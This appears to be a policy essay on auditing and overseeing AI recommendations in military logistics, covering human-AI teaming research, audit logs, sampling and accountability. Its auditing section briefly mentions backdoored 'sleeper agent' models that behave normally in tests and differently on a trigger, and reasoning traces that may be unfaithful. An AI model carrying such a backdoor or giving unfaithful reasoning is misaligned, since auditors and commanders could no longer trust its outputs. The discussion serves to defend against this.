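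Dividing a task between people and AI may help more than having a person check all of the AI's work. In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labour reported better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those studies may explain the difference. In logistics, a battalion could report its stock, a commander could set the priorities and an optimiser could plan the convoys.

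### Explanations

Suppose the software recommends sending 80 containers to depot A, which has room for only 60, and the stated reason is that A has the shortest expected delivery time. The reason is true, but the plan is impossible. A planner who checks only whether the reason makes sense will approve it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that studying each explanation takes effort, so people rarely do it and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. The mere presence of an explanation can make that view more favorable.

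Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. When the display also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, they reached 88 percent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

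In the beer and law school tasks, explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations improved performance by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot the AI's mistakes in that task on their own. A planner may likewise benefit from a reason she can check. If the software justifies a route by showing that the coast road is open, a planner who has just spoken to a driver stuck on that road can reject the route.

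The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second most likely answer alongside its first, but only when the AI's confidence in the first was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they doubted the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

Explanations had a better effect on the Israeli personnel who were reluctant to approve strikes proposed by an AI. They reduced that reluctance and, according to the abstract Schneier reproduces, promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. A reader commented under his post that the added detail was three points of source data. An officer may be able to check these more easily than an account of the AI's reasoning.

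This result agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations raise acceptance. Higher acceptance is an improvement if the proposed strikes are sound, but Shereshevsky reports only willingness to approve. To test whether explanations help officers spot faulty targets, researchers would also have to attach explanations to some wrong targets and count how many the officers approve.

Explanations may work better when people find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded which studies gave participants the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both,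 the combination performed 0.30 better, though the range of uncertainty includes zero. This is plausible because feedback lets people learn which kinds of reasons accompany wrong answers. But only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random.

The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in studies that gave explanations. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Explanations may have raised scores by persuading people to accept more recommendations, without helping them catch errors. If software is right 90 percent of the time and a planner alone is right 70 percent of the time, she will usually score higher by accepting more of its recommendations, even if she can't tell the good ones from the bad.

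### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is well calibrated if recommendations marked "90 percent" are right about 90 percent of the time. People can then save their checking for the doubtful ones. In a sample of written comments from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 90 participants mentioned using the confidence figure, and 27 percent of them had a threshold above which they were likely to accept the answer. Most set it between 80 and 100 percent, but the lowest was 65 percent.

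A fixed threshold works badly if the confidence figure is poorly calibrated. Suppose a planner accepts everything marked above 85 percent without checking, and the software marks 120 recommendations "90 percent". If the figure is accurate, she lets 12 errors through. If the software is right only 70 percent of the time, she lets 36 through, and the display has led her not to check them. If the software instead understates its accuracy, so that recommendations marked "60 percent" are right 95 percent of the time, she will waste hours checking them or reject many that were sound.

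Staff can test calibration by comparing past confidence figures with outcomes, but they need enough cases. If 78 of 100 recommendations marked "90 percent" were right, the figure is almost certainly too high, because well-calibrated software would get 78 or fewer right in less than one in a thousand such sets. With ten recommendations, well-calibrated software would get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time, so a score that low would be weak evidence that the figure is too high. A test on peacetime records is also a poor guide to calibration in a war.

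An optimiser has no natural confidence figure for a plan, because its proof that the plan is optimal doesn't show that the inputs are right. For a forecast, a range is more useful than a percentage for the whole plan. The software could forecast 450 shells a day, with a range of 350 to 550 on eight days out of ten. The staff can then count how often actual use falls within the range. A language model can write "90 percent confident" beneath any plan, and planners should ignore such statements until somebody has compared them with results.

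Even a well-calibrated confidence figure may not improve decisions. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together.

### Answering first or waiting

Procedures can make people think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such procedures with 199 participants on a nutrition task. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. One procedure required participants to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Some participants received the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI. Each participant tried two designs.

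| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after answering, waiting or clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, when the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The procedures reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. On questions the AI got wrong, people using the procedures still did much worse than people with no AI. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

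Overall accuracy barely changed, because people seem to have rejected more correct advice too. The share of correct advice they accepted fell from 72 to 67 percent, though this is a rough calculation and the fall could be due to chance. If the fall is real, it matters more when the software is better. With software that is right 95 percent of the time, the same rates would catch about one more error in every 100 recommendations and reject about five more correct ones. The procedure would then be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least about five times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may be true of blood supplies or the only ship available, but probably not of a routine delivery of tents.

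People also rated the designs that made them think as more complex, and tended to rate the designs that best protected them from wrong advice least favourably. An armed force that relied on user satisfaction surveys could therefore remove a useful safeguard. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from the procedures, at least when the measure was the complete answer, including the replacement ingredient.

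A planner can't draft a whole theatre plan before she opens the software's version, but she could write down three things: which unit she thinks is in most need, roughly how much it should get, and which road or depot is most likely to fail. If the software's plan contradicts her note, she knows where to start checking. None of the studies described here tested such a shortened draft, but it takes only a few minutes and records what she thought before the software could influence her. Staff with less time could use it only for the decisions hardest to reverse.

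### A screen for a logistics planner

The three-site example shows what a planner might need to see alongside a recommendation. The software proposes 80 containers at A, 40 at B and none at C, for an expected total of 552 container-days.

| Feature | What the screen would show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | Free slots at A: 80, counted 9 days ago | Proposal |
| Binding constraints | A's capacity limits this plan; one more slot there would save 0.6 container-days | Proposal |
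| Distinct near-optimal plans | 80/40/0 at 552 container-days; 41/60/19 at about 606 | Some experiments outside the military |
| Change that reverses the choice | Below a 50 percent chance of a northern war, 60/60/0 is better | Proposal |
| Cost of an edit | Moving 20 containers from A to B adds 12 container-days on average but saves 60 in a southern war | A similar display raised acceptance at Zara |

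If the screen shows the date of each stock count, a planner can see which count to check first. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to ask how developers collect a system's data and how often they update it, though this advice doesn't come from an experiment. They also note that conditions can change faster than a model does. Models that had predicted shopping and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A stock count from this morning won't correct a demand forecast based on peacetime use, so the screen should also show the conditions in which developers tested the forecast.

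A constraint is binding if it stops the plan from scoring better. A planner who sees a list of the binding constraints can tell which limits are worth questioning, and may notice that one she expected is missing. For example, if the plan sends 80 containers along a coast road that can carry only 50, and the road's limit isn't on the list, somebody probably forgot to enter it.

Commanders, as well as their staff, need to see alternative plans. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes two problems: a commander may see several plausible targets but give too much weight to the one the software recommends, or the process may narrow the options before she knows there is a choice. Showing her two or three different plans would help with the second problem, but it may not stop her from favouring the plan at the top. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining two answers instead of one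 did not significantly improve accuracy.

Showing what would reverse a choice lets someone challenge the plan without knowing the exact probability of war. But a screen that varies only one input at a time can make a plan look safer than it is. In the example, A remains better than B if the chance of a northern war is 54 percent instead of 60, or if delivery from A in that war takes 2.5 days instead of 2. Either change alone leaves A ahead, but both together make B better. The screen could include a case in which several inputs are slightly worse at once.

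Before a planner confirms an edit, the display should show how much the model estimates it would worsen the plan. Zara's revenue display led franchise managers to accept more of the recommended prices, but not necessarily more of the right ones. Showing the estimate may also discourage good edits, because it counts only what is in the model. The planner therefore needs the estimate for a southern war as well as the average across scenarios.

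All five features take time to read, so they may help less when a deadline is short. An armed force could test each one cheaply. For example, it could give planners a mix of sound plans and plans that rely on an old stock count, show half the planners the date of the count, and compare how often each group catches the faulty plans and how often it changes sound ones.

### Training with faulty recommendations

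Letting people see software fail in training may improve their checking more than warning them that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had met rare failures of the aid in training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, though not all of it. Those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked poorly. The sample is small, and more checking doesn't guarantee that people will catch more errors, but the method would suit a logistics exercise in which some recommendations overfill a depot or use a closed road.

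The exercise should tell planners straight away which recommendations were faulty. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment in their set gave participants no practice and no feedback on outcomes, and that the median number of cases was 30. In three studies with case-by-case data, people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only if they received informative signals. An exercise can supply those signals within minutes, whereas a real depot may take years.

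Most recommendations in a training exercise should be sound. If half are faulty in training but only one in 50 is in use, planners may learn to reject far too many sound ones. Trainers should score planners on both the sound recommendations they reject and the faults they miss.

The case for general lessons about AI is weaker. AI background made no significant difference to over-reliance among the West Point cadets and comparable civilians, but that study did not test training, so a well-designed course might still help. Heng argues for combining AI education with staff who challenge assumptions and institutions that keep audit trails, but his article is about decisions to go to war, and it raises research questions and does not test a course.

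Training can also teach people to leave good automation alone. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that the US Navy teaches F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She argues that armed forces can shape how people use software through testing, rules and rigorous training. The catapult is an easy case, though, because crews repeat the same short task and see the result at once. Planners preparing supplies for a new war have neither repetition nor quick feedback, so a similar rule for them would need much stronger evidence that the software is right.

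### Letting planners adjust the forecast

People who distrust an algorithm may use it more if they can change its output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the changes they were allowed to make mattered little.

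Letting participants make small adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy because the algorithm was better than the participants. The same freedom would tempt people to use a bad algorithm more, so an armed force should establish that its forecasts are good before it offers small adjustments to persuade planners to use them.

Suppose planners can change a forecast of 450 shells by up to 5 percent, or about 22 shells. In the British companies' records, small changes to forecasts seldom helped and sometimes did harm, but a narrow range keeps the harm small. The changes could still add up if every battalion raised its own figure, so headquarters should watch the total. Planners also need a separate way to make large changes, with a stated reason. Without one, the planner who heard about the midnight ceasefire could cut the forecast only to 428 shells, though she expected 50.

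## Auditing recommendations and assigning responsibility

A stated reason for a change is useful only if someone later compares it with what happened. The planner who cut the forecast because of a midnight ceasefire was right if the firing stopped, and the next planner should know that. Auditors can make this comparison, but by then planners have already sent the shells. Auditors therefore also need to do some of their work before anyone uses the software and some while planners are using it.

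### Before use, during use and afterwards

Before a headquarters adopts a program, auditors can test it on past operations. They give it the reports that planners had on a given morning and compare its plan with what units turned out to need. The inputs must not include any later information. If a clerk corrected a count of 900 shells to 700 two days afterwards, the test has to use 900. Language models are harder to test this way because their training text may describe the operation, so a model's good plan for the 2003 advance on Baghdad may partly reflect hindsight.

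Auditors should then change or remove inputs. In the three-site example, closing A puts 60 containers at B and 60 at C, for 696 container-days. An auditor can work this out by hand before running the program. If C closes as well, no plan can place all 120 containers, because B holds only 60. The program should report that no plan exists, but a badly written one may place 60 containers and drop the rest without a warning. Auditors can also test how the program handles a blank access entry, a month-old stock count and a lost connection to half the depots.

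Such tests are less common than a buyer might expect. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from physics-based ones, had ever been adequately validated. They also want a system's scope defined tightly, because users tend to apply a flexible tool to tasks it wasn't tested on. A program that passed tests on peacetime fuel, for example, may still fail on wartime ammunition.

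A good test result doesn't rule out sabotage. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally in tests and differently when a trigger appears. Checks therefore have to continue once the software is in use.

Many of those later checks can be automatic. The software can stop when a stock count is older than, say, 24 hours. A separate, simple program can compare each finished plan with a list of limits that logistics staff maintain. It needs its own list because a check that takes its limits from the optimiser's model will miss any road the model leaves out.

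Another check can flag any unit whose share changes by more than a fifth overnight. Some large changes are correct, so a flag should send the plan to a person instead of blocking it. In the three-site example, half the stock moves when the chance of a northern war falls from 0.42 to 0.41. A cut of 2 percent a day would never raise a flag, but after 30 days the unit would be getting 45 percent less, so the program should also compare today's plan with last month's.

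Auditors compare the recommendation, the decision and the outcome. Suppose the software proposed 700 shells, the commander sent 900 and the battalion fired 820. Her change prevented a shortage of 120 shells but left 80 unused shells that another battalion may have needed. Auditors should judge her decision by what she could have known at the time.

### What the log must contain

| Log entry | Artillery example | What an auditor can check with it |
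|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with dates | 900 shells, counted at 06:00 | Whether the data was wrong or old |
| Model version | Forecasting model updated on Tuesday | Whether errors began with the update |
| Objective and constraints | Trucks carry 1,500; no convoys on the coast road | Whether a limit was missing |
| Alternatives shown | 700/400/400 and 500/500/500 | Whether the planner had a real choice |
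| The person's change | Forecast cut from 450 to 400, or 700 shells raised to 900 | Where human judgement entered |
| Stated reason | "Attack ends tomorrow", from the operations staff at 13:40 | Whether the news was true |
| Time available | Plan opened at 13:52, due at 14:05 | Whether a proper review was possible |
| Result | 900 delivered, 820 fired | How far the forecast and the change were off |

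The log has to cover every run of the program, because a planner can change the forecast, rerun the program and accept the new plan without appearing to override anything. It also has to identify the exact model version. A vendor may update a language model overnight, and after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic some vendors may replace theirs entirely. Without the version, an auditor can't tell whether a series of bad plans resulted from the model or from wartime conditions.

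Some entries prove less than they seem to. A record that a plan was open on a screen for 13 minutes doesn't show that anyone spent that long reading it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep human-readable reasoning traces, the text a language model produces on the way to an answer. These can help an auditor find the step where a plan went wrong. But they may not describe how the model reached its answer, which is presumably why Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the traces to be "faithful".

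The people under review shouldn't be able to edit the log. It also needs protection from the enemy, who could use a complete record of stocks, priorities and political limits to choose targets.

### How many cases to check

Auditors seldom have time to check everything, so they draw a random sample. If a share e of all recommendations is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen case is right is 1 − e, and the chance that n cases are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one error is therefore

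1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one error, an auditor needs 299 cases if the error rate is 1 percent and 59 if it is 5 percent. Reviewers may not recognise every error they draw, and if they recognise only half, the rate they can detect is half the true one.

| True error rate | Cases needed if reviewers recognise every error | Cases needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
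| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At 12 minutes a case, reviewing 299 cases takes about 60 hours and reviewing 598 takes about 120. Auditors can plant known errors to estimate what share reviewers recognise, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be between 27 and 73 percent. If the rate were 27 percent, auditors would need about 1,100 cases for the 1 percent row.

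If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 299 cases, they can conclude with the usual 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. If they recognise only half of the errors, the limit rises to 2 percent. A sample large enough to find errors can still be too small to measure their rate well. If 3 of 299 cases are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

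The cases also have to come from many days and depots. If all the errors fall on one day out of a hundred, an auditor who picks one day at random and checks all its cases has a 1 percent chance of finding one, however many cases that day contains.

Random samples often miss rare, severe errors. Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations, 20 of which concern blood supplies, and 2 of those 20 are wrong. A random sample of 299 has only about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the two. Checking all 20 takes four hours and ensures that a reviewer sees both wrong recommendations. Auditors should therefore check every case in which an error could cost lives and sample the rest at random. They still need the random sample because targeted review covers only the dangers somebody anticipated.

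For example, in a recent audit the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed a statistical sample of 420 from the 81,829 kinds of Navy-owned item that nobody had ordered in at least five years. The sample covered about 0.5 percent of the kinds of item but, at $90.3 million, more than 4 percent of the stock's $2.1 billion value, which suggests the auditors deliberately drew more of the expensive items. The size of the whole stock hardly matters to the formula, so 420 random cases would detect a common fault about as well among 800,000 items as among 81,829.

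### Why followed and overridden cases are hard to compare

Even with a good log, a headquarters can draw the wrong conclusions from comparing the recommendations its planners followed with those they overrode. Suppose 1,000 deliveries produced these results.

| Condition of the roads | On time when planners followed the software | On time when planners overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (800 deliveries) | 722 of 760 (95%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |
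| Disrupted (200 deliveries) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| All | 738 of 800 (92%) | 135 of 200 (68%) |

Overridden deliveries were late less often than the rest on both clear and disrupted roads. The bottom row shows them late more often overall because planners mostly intervened when the roads were bad. A commander who read only that row would conclude that overrides make deliveries late and might forbid them. If the overrides caused the better results on both kinds of road, forbidding them would make about 33 more deliveries late.

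Separating the deliveries by road condition removes only the bias from factors recorded in the log. On disrupted roads, planners may have overridden the software when a driver had just phoned in an easy detour. The overridden deliveries would then have been the easier ones, and the 20-point gap would make the planners look better than they were. An auditor therefore can't assume that the bias always makes the planners look worse.

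The larger difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected plan. If a planner diverts a convoy from the coast road and it arrives safely, the log can't show whether the coast road was safe too. Records of the chosen plan can also be incomplete. A battalion that receives 700 shells and fires them all may have needed 700 or 1,000, and a program that learns from these figures will treat 700 as the demand in either case.

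Replay can fill in facts that didn't depend on the decision, but not how an enemy would have reacted to a convoy that never came. For example, port records show whether the port was closed on the day a planner diverted a ship, so an auditor can calculate the delay the ship would have suffered on its original route.

An auditor can run the software's plan and the planner's through the same thousand simulated storms, attacks and breakdowns and compare the average results. This helps show how far a result depends on an assumption, but the simulated enemy can act only as somebody has programmed it to. If the simulator and the optimiser both leave out a crane strike, a planner who changed the plan because of the strike will appear to have made it worse.

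Randomised trials avoid the bias, at least for orders where a mistake does little harm. When a planner wants to change a routine order for tents or air filters, a computer can decide at random whether her change takes effect. The changed and unchanged orders will then be alike on average in other respects, even those nobody recorded. Alibaba applied the same principle when it randomly assigned orders to two packing algorithms.

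Such a trial needs many orders. Suppose 200 orders go ahead with the planner's change and 12 percent arrive late, while 200 follow the software and 18 percent arrive late. The gap is 6 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point in the software's favour to 13 in the planners'. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points, the trial would need about 550 orders in each group.

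Even a large trial has limits. An order in one group may take a truck from an order in the other, and planners may put less effort into changes that a computer will discard half the time. Nobody should randomise decisions about blood supplies or a brigade's ammunition, and results for tents may not apply to them. For such critical supplies, auditors have to rely on replay, simulation and a careful reading of planners' reasons.

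### The Defense Logistics Agency's bots

At the Defense Logistics Agency, software already completes some work without a person approving each step. The agency uses robotic process automation, which FedScoop describes as software that mimics a worker's keystrokes and mouse actions. A bot might copy an address from a spreadsheet into the purchasing system. Many of the agency's bots are "unattended", meaning they run without an employee logged in.

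Most of the tasks the Defense Logistics Agency describes for its bots are clerical. The agency's *Bot boost* describes bots in its weapons branch that route referrals, write reports, notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery and clean up records after a contract award. Over one award period, these bots processed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 staff hours, or roughly 14 minutes a record. *DLA Aviation analysts improve business processes by creating bots* (Crank, 2018) describes an earlier bot that finds requests that need no further action and cancels them.

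It isn't clear how much of this is AI. The agency's own article, *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025), reported "nearly 200 automations" that together save an estimated 300,000 hours a year, and described them as robotic process automation. Ten months later, *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported "nearly 200 agentic-AI bots" running autonomously. The matching totals suggest that these are largely the same bots under a new label, although the agency may have rebuilt some of them.

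An auditor needs to know whether the system is a bot that follows fixed rules or an agent built on a language model. The bot will treat the same record the same way every time, so testing each type of record covers much of its behavior. The agent may handle two similar records differently, so auditors would have to repeat its tests and keep sampling its work.

The agency has published some of its checks. *Bot boost* says that staff map each process and interview the people who do it before they write a bot, then test the bot under a wide variety of conditions. They keep test plans and demonstration videos for later auditors. Each bot also has its own login, and in Army Times' *Defense Logistics Agency finds improvements through robotic process automation*, an agency official says this makes the bot's work very easy to audit. Auditors can use the login to identify which bot changed a record,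 but they need other evidence to judge whether the change was right.

None of these accounts gives an error rate. Molinaro writes that some bots run around the clock "without human error", but that is true of any program and is little evidence of accuracy. A bot with a wrong rule can repeat the mistake 75,000 times. In *Software bot adoption adds efficiencies to DLA processes* (2021), the Defense Logistics Agency said the measure it watched most closely was hours returned to staff. Wrongly cancelling a request for a spare part also saves time at first, but the unit then has to order the part again. To catch such errors, auditors could sample cancelled requests and count how many units reordered the same part within a month.

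Civilian auditors have found that agencies can lose track of what their bots are allowed to do. FedScoop reported that the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which buys goods and manages buildings for the US government, found seven system security plans that left out bots entirely and ten that didn't list and authorise the bots' access. The inspector general also warned that a bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. The agency replied that its controls made this "technically impossible" and disputed some of the other findings. Even if the agency is right about deletion, an auditor needs a complete list of bots and the records each can change.

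Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) quotes Adarryl Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, as saying that the agency handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day. If each order took 12 minutes to check, checking them all would take 2,000 hours a day, the work of 250 people. One person could check ten random orders a day in two hours. If a new fault spoiled 30 percent of orders, there would be a 97 percent chance that the first day's sample included at least one spoiled order. After a month, the auditor would have checked about 300 orders. If she recognises every error, that is enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one when 1 percent of orders are wrong.

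Roberts said the next step was to keep orders moving without sending them to a person for correction. An audit should examine that change closely, because fewer orders will go to people if the software gets better at handling them, but also if somebody loosens the rule for stopping them.

The agency's experience therefore supports replacing approval with audit for clerical work that staff can easily undo. It doesn't show that this would be safe for deciding which battalion goes short of supplies. Roberts himself would limit AI's role in such decisions. In February 2026 he said that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and should enable decisions instead of making them, according to *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026).

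### What government auditors have found in the data

Government audits of military stock and forecasts give good reason to check the inputs before blaming the software. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) examined the forecasts the Army sends to the Defense Logistics Agency for planned maintenance at its depots. In the 2021 financial year, these forecasts were accurate only 20 percent of the time on average. The Army overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of other parts that it hadn't forecast.

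An auditor who compared just the totals would have seen a gap of only $54 million, because the two errors partly cancel, but mechanics would still have been waiting for the missing parts. Auditors should add up the errors for each part without letting a surplus of one offset a shortage of another. The inspector general blamed limitations in the Army's processes and systems, and a forecasting model trained on records from those systems could repeat the same mistakes faster.

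The Army again had both problems with the M88, a heavy armoured vehicle that recovers broken-down tanks. Minadeo (2025), in *IG tells Army to keep a better eye on spare parts*, reports that the Army held parts nobody wanted while running short of some essential ones.

The Navy audit also concluded that the Navy's supply command had not managed its idle stock effectively. The command paid $9 million to store it in the 2024 financial year. Five years without an order is a good reason to ask whether the Navy needs a part, but some spares exist for failures that happen once in a decade or only in a war. A program that minimised storage costs would recommend throwing out those spares too.

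Other records are more reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its report *DOD Financial Management* (2026) examined Air Force equipment held by contractors. At a Raytheon missile plant, GAO could verify all 187 records in one property system, and every item it sampled from a second system was also correct. GAO still concluded that the Air Force needed to account properly for the rest of its contractor-held equipment. An optimiser that draws on several of these databases may therefore combine reliable and unreliable figures in a plan that doesn't show which are which.

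GAO also notes that the Pentagon has never passed an audit of its accounts as a whole, although every other major federal agency has. That result applies to financial statements, so a planner can't tell from it whether the count at depot A is wrong.

Errors can also enter when data moves between two accurate databases. MeriTalk reported that Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform, collects data from 437 systems, and that the inspector general found the office running it had failed to put several required interface controls in place. These controls check data passing from one system to another, for example by confirming that every record sent has arrived. If some records went missing on the way, a planner could phone the depot, hear that its figures were correct and still receive a plan based on wrong ones.

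These audits concern stock, forecasts and data links. They don't test AI recommendations, and they don't show how often bad data led to a bad allocation.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on military autonomy, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not to logistics recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't even cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. A program that divides shells among three battalions is even further outside its scope.

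They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support systems. Their version would require one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement, human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and system records that auditors can read. Their memo is a policy proposal about the use of force, so the directive probably still wouldn't cover a fuel schedule even if the Pentagon accepted the whole proposal. Reviewing every item as carefully as a target also wouldn't work well for 10,000 purchase orders a day.

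More general policy does apply to logistics software, but the emphasis has shifted towards adoption. Probasco and colleagues describe lengthy Pentagon guidance from 2021 on the responsible use of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy directing the department to adopt AI faster and remove obstacles to it. In October Andrew Mapes, the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer, said leaders expected every part of the department to share its data for use in decisions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Wider sharing should help auditors trace incorrect figures, but it will also spread them to more programs.

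In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, Congress provided for a team to assess AI models and develop a standard framework for doing so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. A standard test of a model would help buyers, but it wouldn't show whether a particular headquarters had left a road limit out of its plan.

British rules are broader. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, which covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It requires parts of the ministry to have senior officers responsible for their use of AI. These AI-specific rules therefore cover a British program for allocating fuel, whereas an American commander has to work out her audit duties from general guidance, contracts and her own orders.

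### Who answers for a harmful allocation

Suppose the software recommends 700 shells, a planner approves the plan, and the battalion runs out under fire. The planner is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. She should answer for the checks she had the time and information to make. If she received the plan 13 minutes before the deadline and couldn't reach the depot, it's unfair to hold her responsible for the stock count.

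Other people may be responsible for the cause of the shortage. If the depot recorded 200 shells that had already left, whoever owns the stock record should explain the count. If the program lacked a limit, the developer is responsible if the staff had specified it, and the staff are responsible if they hadn't. If the data and the program were sound but the commander had ranked another battalion first, the shortage followed from her priorities, and she should be able to defend them.

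The commander also answers for how her headquarters uses the software. She accepted the tool, set the deadline and decided how many people would review its plans. Armed forces traditionally hold that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and this still applies when a program makes the recommendation.

Some errors fall outside all of these people's duties. A depot may correct its count at 10:00 while the planning software still uses a copy from 08:00. The depot's record is right, the program works as designed and the planner sees nothing unusual. Somebody needs to be responsible for the link between the two systems, and the missing controls at Advana suggest that this job is easy to neglect.

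Naming one accountable person, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would prevent people from shifting blame to one another. It works only if that person has the authority to stop the software and enough time to understand it. Otherwise, the rule merely determines in advance who will be blamed. A commander should also keep the explanation of an error separate from any punishment for it, because staff who expect punishment will stop reporting mistakes.

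Developers may be the hardest to hold to account, since they work for a company. The contract should require the company to keep old versions of the model and give auditors the logs. Without the old version, nobody can rerun a recommendation to find out whether the model or its inputs caused a shortage.

### Auditing during a war

Staff in a war may fairly object that they have no time for auditing. Planners who can't properly review 600 recommendations in a shift can't also audit all 600, and an auditor who keeps interrupting them may cause them to make mistakes.

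Software can record the inputs, model version, constraints and times automatically, so planners have to type only their reason for changing a recommendation. If three planners change a total of 60 recommendations in a shift and spend 20 seconds on each reason, that takes them 20 minutes altogether. Someone outside the headquarters can read the log later, so the planners needn't do that either.

Staff can also set the depth of an audit by how much harm an error would do and how easily they could undo it. A transfer of 90 shells that a truck could bring back the next day needs only the automatic checks and a place in the random sample. If the only available ship can go to just one of two ports, a second person needs to check the inputs before it sails, and the decision needs a full review afterwards. If the ship can't wait for the second check, the commander has to decide whether to accept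 the risk, and the log should record her decision.

Even a small daily sample can reveal a rise in errors. If the error rate is normally 1 percent, ten random cases a day will include two or more errors on only about one day in 230, so two errors in a day are a good reason to widen the check or return to manual planning for that kind of supply. Auditors can leave slower work, such as comparing overrides with outcomes, until the fighting eases, but not for so long that planners repeat the same error for months.

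An armed force can also begin with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, says it is doing this with AI agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October 2026 that staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone. He said that for now a person remains involved in all the work. Logistics staff could use the same method for routine orders, where they see results quickly. They would learn much less about prepositioned stock this way, because the results may take years to appear.

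When staff sort decisions by how easily they can be undone, the results can become outdated. A shipment that a truck could have brought back on Monday may be stranded by Wednesday if a bridge on its route is down. Staff should therefore sort the decisions again whenever a route, ship or permission changes.
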